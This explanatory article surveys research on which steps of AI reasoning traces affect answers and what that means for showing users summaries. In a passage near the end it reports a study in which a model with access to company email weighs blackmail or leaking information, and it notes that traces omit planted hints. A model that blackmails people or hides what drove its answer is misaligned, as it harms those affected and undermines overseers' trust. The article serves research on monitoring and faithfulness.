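# Showing Users Summaries of AI Reasoning Instead of Full Traces: Which Reasoning Steps Affect the Answer

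## Reasoning traces, summaries and what it means for a step to matter

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. The full text of that working is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A reasoning summary is a shorter text, usually written by a second model, that users see instead of the trace. Most commercial providers now hide the trace and show users either a summary or nothing.

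Researchers have tried to measure which parts of a trace affect the answer, and several groups find that most parts hardly do. Whether a short summary can omit those parts and lose very little depends a good deal on what "affect" means, and researchers do not all define it the same way.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The model takes in the whole text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and attaches it to the end, and the model runs again on the slightly longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

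Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's input, Sₖ is the text after k rounds, M is the model and ⊕ means "attach to the end". The trace comes out of this loop, and so does the final answer.

Only the text carries over from one round to the next. The model computes many internal values, called activations, to produce each token. The software stores some of them to save time, but these are only values the model would otherwise recompute from the same text. Levy and colleagues compare this to solving a problem at a whiteboard with a memory that resets every ten seconds, adding one word between resets. A person doing this would write down intermediate results, since they will have only the board after the next reset. They might also do several sums in their head and write only the last one, or use a shorthand that nobody else can read.

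Each word in a reasoning trace can depend on every earlier one, but the model may put almost no weight on a given sentence. To test whether a sentence affects the answer, a researcher can cut the trace at any point and have the model continue from there to a new final answer. Each complete continuation is called a rollout. Because the model samples its words at random, a hundred rollouts from the same point give a spread of answers. The researcher can also get a forced answer, which takes less compute, by interrupting the model at that point and adding a phrase such as "the final result is" so that it answers at once.

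The unit in these experiments is the step, usually a sentence. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) argues that a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several reasoning moves. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) splits traces at blank lines instead. Both methods produce many steps. The 20 traces that Bogdan and colleagues took from a 14-billion-parameter open model working on hard mathematics problems averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Roughly a third of the sentences were calculation and a fifth recalled facts or formulas, while 14% expressed doubt or backtracked.

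### An example, and two ways to summarise it

An invented trace, far shorter than a real one, starts from this question. A theatre has 14 rows of 12 seats. It keeps the front and back rows closed and reserves the two end seats of every row for staff. How many seats can it sell?

1. I need the number of seats the theatre can sell.
2. Plan: count every seat, take away the shut rows, then take away the staff seats.
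3. 14 × 12 = 168 seats in all.
4. The two shut rows hold 24, which leaves 144.
5. Staff have 2 seats in each of 14 rows, so 28, which leaves 116.
6. Wait, I already took out the shut rows, so only 12 rows count here.
7. 12 × 2 = 24, and 144 − 24 = 120.
8. Check: 12 open rows with 10 seats to sell in each, and 12 × 10 = 120.
9. The answer is 120.

Step 5 is a wrong turn and step 6 corrects it. A second model writes the summary from this text and an instruction, normally without seeing the first model's activations, so the instruction has a large effect on the summary. *MEMENTO* (2026), a project on teaching models to manage their own context, instructs the summariser to cut each block of the trace to about a tenth of its length without adding reasoning or correcting mistakes, and to keep "important rejected attempts". The instruction in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*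 (2026) allows at most seven steps and includes the line "Remove failed or irrelevant attempts."

For the theatre example, a summary that followed the *MEMENTO* instruction might read "168 seats, less 24 in shut rows; first took staff seats from 14 rows, corrected to 12; 120". A summary that followed the other instruction might read "168 − 24 − 24 = 120", and readers couldn't tell from it that the model had made a mistake along the way. Both instructions come from research tools, but a provider that shows users summaries also has to choose whether to include corrected mistakes.

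### Four questions about a step

A step's necessity is how much worse the answer gets when that step is changed or removed and the rest of the trace is kept. For example, if step 3 is changed from 168 to 178 and the model continues from there without correcting the number, it will end at 130. Studies differ on how much of the trace they keep. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) keeps the steps before the one being tested, slightly changes the numbers in that step, and makes the model answer immediately. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) inserts a faulty step and has a model rewrite the later steps. Keeping the original later steps would spoil the test on the theatre trace, because 120 appears in three of them and the model could simply copy it.

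*Does it change if the model resumes from a different step?* The researcher cuts the trace just before the step, without planting an error, and lets the model continue. If the cut comes before step 3, the model will multiply 14 by 12 and get 168 again in practically every rollout. The multiplication therefore scores about zero, although the subtraction depends on it. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any point in its trace. A step that works out one part of the expression is logically necessary but adds nothing to the model's chance of success. They do not count this as a flaw in the measure, since the chance was already that high before the step.

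The correction in step 6, by contrast, has a large effect. Suppose 40% of rollouts recover from the wrong turn and end at 120 when they start just before step 6, and 95% end at 120 when they start just after it. The step then raises that share by 55 percentage points. Bogdan and colleagues describe a real trace with a similar correction. The question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by counting five digits of four bits each, which gives 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In rollouts, accuracy declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set about converting the number through decimal, which leads to the correct answer of 19. Forced answers did not reveal the importance of sentence 13, probably because deciding to calculate something is of little use to a model that has to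 answer before calculating it.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as important if the model cannot reach the correct answer once that step is deleted. The theatre trace still reads well without steps 5 and 6. If only step 6 is deleted, the text jumps from 116 to 120 without explanation, but a model that reads to the end will still answer 120. The correction made a 55-point difference in rollouts, but deleting it does not change the answer.

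Deletion leads to the companion of necessity, which is sufficiency: how far a step, or a set of steps, leads to the answer without the support of the rest. It has an obvious trap. Step 9 is sufficient all by itself, because the model need only copy it. Nikankin and colleagues therefore throw out steps that merely state the answer, and they also require that the steps left over form a text the model could plausibly have written for that question. Zhao and colleagues measure sufficiency one step at a time. With P for the model's confidence in its original answer, their two quantities are

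necessity = P(earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(earlier steps intact, step altered)

sufficiency = P(earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(earlier steps altered, step altered)

Yu and colleagues treat sufficiency as a property of the whole chain, which is sufficient if it yields the correct answer. They illustrate this with three model responses to the sum 99² + 99 + 1. One reaches the correct answer but includes unnecessary steps, another is incomplete and fails, and the third includes only the steps it needs. The terms "necessity" and "sufficiency" come from the theory of causation. Pearl shows in *Probabilities of causation* that the two are independent of each other and argues that an explanation of a particular case should draw on both.

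*Does a reader need the step to check the answer?* This depends on what the reader knows and is trying to find out, not on what the model would have done without the step, so rollouts can't settle it. Step 8 is the quickest way for a person to confirm that 120 is right, but the model already had 120 in step 7 and would almost certainly have given it without step 8.

### When two steps do the same work

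Suppose two people throw stones at a window, the stones hit it at the same instant, and either would have broken the glass. If one person hadn't thrown, the window would still have broken, so neither throw seems to have made a difference. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Andreas and Guenther (2022) list it among the problem cases for accounts of causation based on what would have happened otherwise.

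Steps 7 and 8 of the theatre trace each reach 120 by a different route, so deleting only one of them doesn't change the answer, and tests of single steps give both a score of zero. A summariser that used those scores to choose steps could drop both, leaving the summary with no derivation of the answer.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, report that models often restate a removed idea later in the trace, so removing it once can hide its effect. Nikankin and colleagues work with sets of steps because they found that intervening on a single step often produced no measurable change. Bogdan and colleagues say their own analysis does not fully handle overdetermination, where several steps would each be enough to lead to the answer.

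The sufficiency test partly avoids the difficulty. It changes the numbers in every step before the check, including step 7, and tests whether step 8 still brings the model to 120. Zhao and colleagues show one case in which the model ignored a correct self-check and gave a wrong answer, and another in which it followed the check and recovered. A zero from rollouts is therefore ambiguous. According to Du and colleagues, it means either that the outcome was already secure or that the step contained nothing useful. A summary can safely omit a step that contained nothing useful, but if the outcome was already secure, the summary may still need one of the steps that secured it.

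### Effect, faithfulness and correctness

Faithfulness is how accurately a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. A step that had no effect is a poor account of where the answer came from, but a step can also affect the answer without explaining it. Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. A program that extends the sequence needs the 14 to compute 42, but the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 does not explain how the program got 42, because the list does not include the rule. They also imagine a program that adds ten to every number it writes and subtracts ten from every number it reads, so its list runs 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program can still compute each new term from the earlier entries, but a person who takes the entries at face value is wrong about all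 of them.

This shows that it can happen but doesn't establish that it usually does. Levy and colleagues do not rule out that training on ordinary language makes models likely to use words in roughly their ordinary sense.

Whether a step is correct is also a separate question from whether it is faithful. Step 5 of the theatre trace is wrong, but it may be an exact record of what the model computed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes the opposite situation, which it calls silent error correction. A trace gives the long side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then carries on with 13 and reaches the right perimeter. The false step had no effect on the answer, and the trace doesn't show the computation that replaced it. The paper includes correctness in its definition of faithfulness. For judging summaries, it seems better to keep the two separate,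 because a summariser that corrects step 5 without flagging the change makes the text more correct but less faithful.

A trace can also omit something that affected the answer. Barez and colleagues cite tests in which researchers planted an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer in its trace about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, but a summary made by selecting steps from any model's trace will lack whatever the trace omitted.

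### From few steps to a summary

A reasoning step is consequential if it measurably changes the model's chance of reaching its answer. The argument for summaries is that only a minority of steps are consequential and a summary has room for a minority, so a user who reads a summary of the consequential steps loses little.

The argument has some merit. *ReTrace* (2025), a tool for visualising traces, is built on the premise that people can rarely read raw traces at scale, so it offers summaries at several levels with the detail available on demand. Nikankin and colleagues come close to making the same argument when they suggest that a small core of sufficient steps may be more informative to monitor than the full trace.

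Summarizing a trace by its consequential steps requires somebody to identify those steps, and to do so from the text alone if a second model writes the summary. An example from Du and colleagues suggests this is difficult. While working on a geometry problem, a model wrote twice, in similar words, that it might have made an error. One of these steps did not change its chance of reaching its final answer, while the other, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. There may also be no single list of consequential steps, because different measures rank the steps differently.

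The summariser then has to keep those steps. If it were told to remove failed attempts, it would probably drop step 6 of the theatre trace along with the mistake that step corrects, even though step 6 had a far larger effect in the imagined rollouts above than the multiplication it would keep.

Leaving out steps that didn't affect the answer also works only if users don't need them. Step 8 is the most useful step for someone checking the theatre's figure, though it had no effect on the answer. An overseer looking for signs of misconduct may care most about a plan that the model wrote down and then dropped, even if the answer would have been the same without it.

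## Experiments that corrupt a step and watch the answer

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a step is to corrupt the step and see whether the answer changes. Researchers began doing this before reasoning models existed, with traces of only a few sentences. Later experiments use much longer traces, which make the results harder to interpret.

### Early tests on short traces

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant to think step by step about questions from eight multiple-choice tests. Its traces averaged four sentences.

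The researchers cut off each trace after every sentence and asked the assistant to answer immediately. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the answer after the full trace differed from the answer with no reasoning more than 60% of the time. On three sets of science questions, it differed less than 10% of the time.

The researchers also had a second model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, then let the assistant write the rest. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those people owned at least four, which is 7.2% of the population. When the second model changed the 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%. The eight tests ranked in nearly the same order as before, with AQuA and LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the most sensitive to damage.

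Two other tests checked whether the trace helped for reasons unrelated to the content of its steps. Strings of dots in place of the trace didn't raise accuracy, so extra computing time alone doesn't explain why reasoning helped. Rewording the start of the trace made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that its wording carried hidden, useful information.

A trace could change the answer without improving it. On LogiQA, reasoning changed the answer fairly often but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, and on HellaSwag, a text-completion test, it lowered accuracy by nearly five. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on a trace when it can already predict the answer confidently.

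None of these models had the training in long reasoning that current models get, and the result on rewording has not held for newer ones. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the traces of nine open reasoning models and tested seven kinds of change. Rewording the trace so far reduced accuracy more consistently than any of the other six, which included planting false facts. About 15% of the sentences in an undisturbed trace expressed doubt, against 7% in the reworded text, and the models then continued in the same confident style. Phrases like "wait, let me check" seem to help the model catch its own errors, though a summariser would probably cut them as padding. Cutting them from a user's summary can't harm the answer, since the model never reads the summary, but it does hide part of how the model got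 there.

### The True-Thinking Score

A four-sentence trace hardly needs a summary. For longer traces, Zhao and colleagues score each sentence separately by combining the necessity and sufficiency effects defined in the previous section. They call the result the True-Thinking Score, or TTS:

TTS = ½(|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|)

To calculate it, they shift the numbers in the step up or down by one, two or three. They then add "The final result is" directly after the step and record the model's confidence in the answer it reached with its full trace. They do this with the earlier steps intact for the necessity effect, and with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered for the sufficiency effect. The later steps don't affect the measurement because the model has to answer before reaching them.

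Step 8 of the theatre trace, the check that 12 × 10 = 120, illustrates why they use both. Suppose the model's confidence in 120 is as follows:

| | Step 8 intact | Step 8 altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The score is ½(0.01 + 0.50) = 0.255. The check would score only 0.01 on necessity alone, because step 7 has already supplied the answer. When the earlier numbers are altered, step 7 no longer supports the answer, and the check makes a large difference. In a post about the work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues call this distinction "and" versus "or", because some steps lead to the answer only in combination with earlier ones, while others can lead to it independently. The formula takes absolute values, so a step that misleads the model scores as high as one that helps it by the same amount.

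Most steps in real traces score far lower than 0.255. Zhao and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, distilled from the larger DeepSeek-R1, on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Steps scored around 0.03 on average, with only 6.4% above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7.

They also ran newer and mostly larger models on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and counted the steps that scored 0.005 or less. These made up nearly 60% of the steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models tended to have a smaller share of these steps, but Kimi-K2.6, with around a trillion parameters, had a larger share than the 120B Nemotron model.

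High-scoring and low-scoring steps alternate throughout a trace, so a summariser could not simply keep one stretch of it. Most low-scoring steps are intermediate calculations, but some are self-checks. In one trace the model found that the side of an octagon was about 4.142 inches, wrote "Wait", repeated the calculation with more decimal places and got 4.14 again. Every step of that check scored below 0.005. The post reports that about 12% of self-checking steps scored below 0.005 for the distilled Qwen model and 21% for a Nemotron model, so most self-checks in those two models seem to have had at least some measurable effect.

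### Removing the low-scoring steps

Removing many steps together could change the answer even if each has a tiny effect on its own, because small effects might add up, and two steps might each be dispensable only because the other is there. Zhao and colleagues therefore ranked the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces on MATH, deleted them starting from the lowest-ranked, and gave the model what was left. Accuracy mostly held when they deleted the lowest-scoring half, but it fell quickly when they started from the highest-ranked steps instead.

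This is the paper's best evidence that a short selection of steps can replace a full trace. But a step that merely states the answer can easily get a high score, because once the earlier numbers have all changed, it may be the only place where the right answer appears. Nikankin and colleagues remove such steps before testing what remains, while Zhao and colleagues don't describe doing so. If the remaining half of the trace includes the answer, the model can copy it, and its accuracy is then weak evidence about the other remaining steps.

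The self-training experiment is less open to this objection because the model has to write its own trace. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 examples of reasoning from MATH with the lower-scoring half of the steps removed. On new MATH problems, its accuracy stayed at 88% while the average length fell from 732 tokens to 488. The paper's abstract calls this a 66% reduction, but the length fell by one third, and roughly 66% remained. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems not used in the training, accuracy rose from 76% to 87% and length fell by a fifth. So at least one model can learn to do without many of the low-scoring steps, though most summaries cut much more than a third of the trace.

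They also tested whether the model's activations reflect the score. They took the average activations on steps that scored at least 0.9, subtracted the average on steps that scored zero, and added the difference to the activations on a corrupted step that the model had been ignoring. On problems from AMC, another school competition, this changed the distilled Qwen model's correct answer to a wrong one in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random direction. The score therefore seems to reflect a real difference in how the model processes steps, at least at the two extremes.

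### What a low score can mean

A step can score near zero for at least three reasons. Zhao and colleagues call low-scoring steps "decorative," which suggests only one of them, that the model wrote the step for show.

If the model can answer the question without the trace, its confidence will be close to 1 whichever step is corrupted. This is probably true of many MATH problems for a trillion-parameter model.

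The opposite can happen near the start of a difficult problem, where a model that has to answer at once is very unlikely to give its eventual answer, whether the step is intact or altered. If its confidence in that answer is 0.012 with the step intact and 0.008 with it altered, whether or not the earlier steps are intact, the step scores 0.004 and counts as decorative, even if everything afterwards depends on it. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher. It also weakens the inference in their post that harder problems don't lead to more faithful reasoning, which is based on the many low scores on AIME. Some of those steps may have scored low because the model was still far from solving a hard problem.

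Steps without numbers are also difficult to test. The paper's appendix explains that the researchers delete these steps because they contain no number to shift. But a model forced to answer never gets to carry out a plan such as "I'll count the open rows first", so the test will rarely reveal the plan's value. The same problem arises with the turning point in Bogdan and colleagues' binary-digits trace.

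Zhao and colleagues' results give some reason to distrust deletion. When they used deletion to pick the important steps and repeated the activation experiment on AMC, the flip rate for the distilled Qwen model was 1.5% instead of 55%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deletion, because the repeated experiment also left out the sufficiency half of the score. Deletion also can't explain most of the low scores, since most low-scoring steps are calculations. Still, a summary made from the highest-scoring steps would probably contain results without the plan that led to them.

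The researchers used a better method than deletion on a set of common-sense questions that mostly lack numbers. They had GPT-5 write a subtly wrong version of each step, for example replacing "bookstores" with "train stations" in a sentence about where to buy magazines. Most scores were low on these questions too.

The share of decorative steps also depends on the threshold researchers choose. A score of 0.005 means that altering the step changes the model's confidence by half a percentage point on average. Zhao and colleagues treat the score as a continuous measure, but they have some evidence that the threshold could be higher. In the activation experiment, steps that scored below 0.03 were practically indistinguishable from steps that scored zero. Raising the threshold to 0.03 would classify even more steps as decorative.

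Other researchers use different cut-offs and scales. Du and colleagues count a step as consequential if it durably shifts the model's expected score by at least 0.1. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) classifies a model's reasoning on a whole task, and calls it decorative if the trace adds no more than 20 percentage points of accuracy and the measure of step necessity is 20% or lower. If necessity is that low but the trace adds more than 20 points, the paper calls the reasoning "scaffolding". This category is useful because a trace can help a great deal even when hardly any single step is necessary. Readers need to know the test and the cut-off to interpret a claim that 60% of steps are decorative.

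### Letting the model continue after the error

A model that is forced to answer cannot first notice the corrupted step and write a correction. To let the model do so, Jia and Mu (*From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, 2026) take a question that it answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupt one step, delete everything after it and have the model continue.

In one of Jia and Mu's examples, a girl with five apples buys three more, and the corrupted step changes the three to seven, for a total of 12. The model might write "So she has 8 apples total", as if the error were not there, which they call silent bypass. It might write "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7", which is self-correction. Or it might accept the 12 and give a wrong answer, which is error propagation.

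The experiment used questions from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The main model, Gemma-2-9B, has nine billion parameters and no special training in reasoning. It produced 21,238 continuations. The table gives each model's error propagation rate, with its accuracy on undamaged questions in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
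|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed the planted error more often on question sets where they were less accurate. On GSM8K, Gemma bypassed the error 94.5% of the time.

These figures do not isolate the effect of difficulty, because Jia and Mu had corrupted the GSM8K traces by changing numbers or arithmetic signs, and the others by changing text, for instance by confidently asserting a wrong answer. They then tested the missing combinations. With text corruptions on GSM8K, errors propagated 6.5% of the time, close to the 3.9% for the original GSM8K corruptions. With number changes on the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, errors propagated 64.5% of the time, 16 times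 the GSM8K rate for the same kind of corruption. In a statistical model of all the results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of corruption for 0.8%.

That split probably makes the type of corruption look less important than it is. On those same multistep arithmetic problems, text corruptions led to error propagation 18.6% of the time, compared with 64.5% for number changes. The statistical model treats multistep arithmetic as a separate difficulty level that contains only number changes, so it counts part of the effect of corruption type as difficulty. Difficulty still dominates when Jia and Mu use coarser levels. The cleanest evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, which all have the same question format and corruptions. Error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma is right 93% of the time, to more than 50% in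 college mathematics, where it is right 36% of the time.

Jia and Mu also had two people label 500 continuations by hand for whether the error had propagated. The two always agreed with each other, but they often disagreed with the automatic labels on BIG-Bench Hard, because the scoring software had misparsed answers that were words or letters. In a very small random sample of 60 continuations, the hand labels showed error propagation in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The hand-labeled rates were 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the three benchmarks stayed in the same order, but the gap between them was smaller.

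The boundary between bypass and self-correction is much less certain. Jia and Mu sorted the continuations with keyword rules and gave the unclear cases to a language model. They later had the language model re-sort every continuation that recovered the right answer, using four versions of its instructions, and the share labeled as bypass ranged from 4% to 89%. The human labels suggest the published figures overstate self-correction.

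### Reasoning models often recover

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is the only one of the three models trained in long reasoning, and its results don't follow the pattern. Error propagation was low throughout, and lower on MMLU than on GSM8K. Jia and Mu attribute this partly to self-checking that the model learned in training, and partly to their decision to keep only answers with at least four steps, which changed the mix of questions.

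A detail in Jia and Mu's appendix suggests another explanation for the results. This model writes a reasoning trace and then a numbered solution for the user, and they corrupted the solution. If the undamaged trace was still in the model's context, the model could have found the right answer there. The results may therefore be better evidence about the solution that follows a trace than about the trace itself.

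Von Recum and colleagues corrupted reasoning traces at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and sampled eight continuations each time. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly every problem in at least five of the eight continuations. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy when the researchers inserted five wrong steps in succession, with some of the model's own reasoning between them. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well.

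The models reacted to the corrupted steps. They expressed doubt more often immediately afterward, then returned to their usual level within about five sentences. After a planted wrong step, eight of nine models wrote between 9% and 32% more text than in the original trace, and the ninth wrote far more. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the step, because it may have found the error and spent several sentences repairing it. A test that looks only at answers would score such a step as having no effect, even though it changed the trace.

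Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model in the study had solved, to be sure that any failure came from the corruption. According to Jia and Mu, models recover most easily on such problems. Reasoning models may do worse on problems near the limit of their ability, but these results can't show whether they do.

### Whether harder questions make steps matter more

On addition problems, Lanham and colleagues had seen a pattern similar to Jia and Mu's. A model gave the same answer with and without reasoning more often when the sum was easier. Du and colleagues likewise expect harder question sets to produce a larger share of consequential steps.

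In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave two small Qwen models chains of two to six lookups among invented words. For each step, they worked out in advance which wrong answer the model should give if it used a changed version of that step. They then left the text unchanged and overwrote the activations on the step's words with activations from a run in which the step named a different word.

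Qwen3-4B gave the predicted wrong answer about 77% of the time, and the length of the chain made little difference. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six. This weaker model relied less on its written steps as the task got harder, while Gemma and Llama relied on theirs more. This is possibly because a model could still answer Jia and Mu's hard questions correctly by following its own reasoning, whereas Qwen3-1.7B may have been losing track of its steps. The study doesn't test this, and two models are not enough to establish a trend.

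These lookup results are also a reason not to quote a single share of consequential steps for all tasks. Each step in a lookup chain supplies a word that the next one needs, and about three quarters of the steps affected Qwen3-4B's answer. Traces on competition problems contain restatements, abandoned approaches and repeated checks, so it is not surprising that a smaller share of their steps affects the answer.

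If Jia and Mu's pattern holds for larger models, a summary can leave out nearly any step on easy questions without misleading the user about what the answer depended on, but on hard questions a wrong step is more likely to carry through to the answer, and the user needs to see it to catch it. Jia and Mu similarly argue that automated monitoring is most needed on hard questions, where a model is most likely to follow an error to the end. But they tested no model larger than nine billion parameters, and models of that size fail at questions that current leading models answer easily.

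The results also differ on where in a trace the important steps are. In Jia and Mu's study, error propagation was 33.5% for errors a quarter of the way through the trace and 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through. Von Recum and colleagues also found that early damage does more harm. The True-Thinking Score, however, tends to rise towards the end of the trace. This is probably because an early error can spread through many later steps if the model continues, but a forced answer cuts off those steps. A summariser would therefore favour the start or the end of the trace depending on which measure it followed.

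### Errors the model would not have made

All of these experiments put text into the trace that the model didn't write. The model might reject a planted error for being out of place, even if it would have relied on a similar sentence of its own.

Macar and colleagues studied scenarios in which a model with access to a company's email considers blackmail or leaking information. They inserted sentences into its reasoning to discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context had little effect on what the model did. The effects were much larger when the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences and picked one with the intended meaning. For some kinds of sentence, this eliminated the harmful behaviour completely.

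This may not apply equally to mathematics, which would make it a less serious problem for the studies above. On MATH problems, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten insertions failed to influence the text immediately after them in 9% of cases, compared with 32% for sentences the model had generated itself. They suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a change of strategy does. Jia and Mu also found that the size of a numerical error made little difference. On multistep arithmetic, Gemma followed the error 68% of the time when they added one to a number and 66% of the time when they doubled it, so it wasn't rejecting larger errors for being more conspicuous. Jia and Mu add that models do encounter errors they didn't write, in tool outputs, retrieved documents and reasoning passed on by other models.

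Editing the text can also exaggerate how much a model relies on a step. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane repeated their lookup experiment by changing the word in the written step, Qwen3-4B gave the predicted wrong answer 88% of the time, compared with 77% when they changed only the activations. The gap was about 20 percentage points on the easiest chains and 7 on the longest. They conclude that tests based on editing text give an upper limit on this reliance. Part of the gap may come from the activation method itself. Even overwriting the activations on the original fact in the question changed the answer only 83% of the time, so the method would probably have fallen short of 88% anyway.

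Artificial errors can therefore make a step look more or less important than it is, depending on the task. To address this, Macar and colleagues let the model write the replacement. Counterfactual importance, a measure that compares the final answers a model reaches with and without the original step, also relies on replacements written by the model.

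## Experiments that rerun the model from each step

Bogdan and colleagues introduced counterfactual importance and use it to look for "thought anchors", their term for the few sentences that steer the rest of a trace. Each rerun continues to a full answer, so the model has time to carry out a plan or correct a mistake.

### How to calculate counterfactual importance

To score one sentence, the researchers cut the trace just before it and have the model continue from there 100 times. Each continuation, or rollout, begins with a replacement for that sentence. They then cut the trace just after the original sentence and collect 100 more rollouts, all of which keep it.

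Many replacements only reword the original sentence, so they reveal little about what would happen without it. The researchers therefore keep only replacements that differ in meaning. They use a small language model to turn the original and the replacement into lists of numbers, then calculate how similar the two lists are. They discard replacements that score above 0.8, the median in their data.

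Finally, they compare the answers in the two sets of rollouts using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

importance = Σ P(answer without the sentence) × ln [ P(answer without) / P(answer with) ]

The sum runs over all the answers the model gives. Suppose 30% of rollouts are correct without the sentence and 80% with it, and that the wrong rollouts all give the same wrong answer. Then

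0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) = −0.294 + 0.877 ≈ 0.58 nats

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

The score doesn't show whether the sentence helped or hurt. A sentence that cut accuracy from 80% to 30% would score 0.53 nats, almost as much as the one in this example. The score also grows quickly near certainty. Step 6 of the theatre trace raised the share of correct rollouts from 40% to 95%, a rise only five points larger than the one here, but it scores 1.14 nats.

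The filter has drawbacks, too. Bogdan and colleagues warn that a score becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements pass the filter, and calculations produce different replacements less often than plans and expressions of doubt. The filter may also hide one of the main ways a calculation can affect the answer. Models that compare sentences tend to rate "14 × 12 = 168" and "14 × 12 = 178" as nearly identical, so the filter would probably discard a replacement that got the multiplication wrong.

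### Plans and doubts score higher than calculations

Bogdan and colleagues ran a 14-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems. They chose ten hard problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect trace from each, which gave the 20 traces described in the first section. They ignored everything after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

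For comparison, they forced the model to answer 100 times at each sentence and measured how much the answers changed from one sentence to the next. Calculations ranked highest on this measure, while plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, ranked highest on counterfactual importance. Calculations and recalled facts had lower counterfactual importance, self-checks also scored fairly low, and statements of the final answer scored lowest. The researchers repeated the work on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with the same ten problems, and plans and doubts again scored higher than calculations and recalled facts.

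Both rankings can be right, because forced answers identify the calculation that produces a number, while rollouts identify the decision that made that calculation almost inevitable.

In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) distinguish a model's *commitment*, the chance that a forced answer at some point in the trace would be correct, from its *verdict*, the chance that the model will end up correct if it continues. They inserted a misleading sentence at 90 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the correct answer. The sentence claimed that there had been an error and gave a wrong answer as the correct one. Forced answers immediately afterwards were correct only 32% of the time. When the model continued, it was correct 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. Measuring importance by forced answers would therefore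 make this sentence one of the most important in the trace, even though it would hardly matter when measured by rollouts.

A summariser that selected steps using forced answers would keep 168, 144 and 120 from the theatre trace, which a reader needs to check the arithmetic. One that used rollouts would keep the correction, which better explains how the model avoided the wrong answer. If a summary has room for only one of these, its designers have to choose which readers it is for.

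Not every expression of doubt is important, either. *The Shape of Overthinking (2026)* reports that an early, isolated change of course is often associated with correct answers, while repeated backtracking late in a trace is associated with wrong ones. This is a correlation, and a hard problem could cause both the backtracking and the wrong answer. But it's a reason for a summary to include roughly when and how often the model changed course.

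### From 20 bits to 19

The paper's main worked example is the problem from the first section about the number of bits in hexadecimal 66666. After first guessing 20, the model considered whether every digit really takes four bits, concluded that it probably does, and repeated 20 in sentence 11. In sentence 12 it proposed verifying this by either converting the number or checking for "any leading zero that might affect the bit count". In sentence 13 it proposed calculating the number's decimal value and working out how many bits that value would need.

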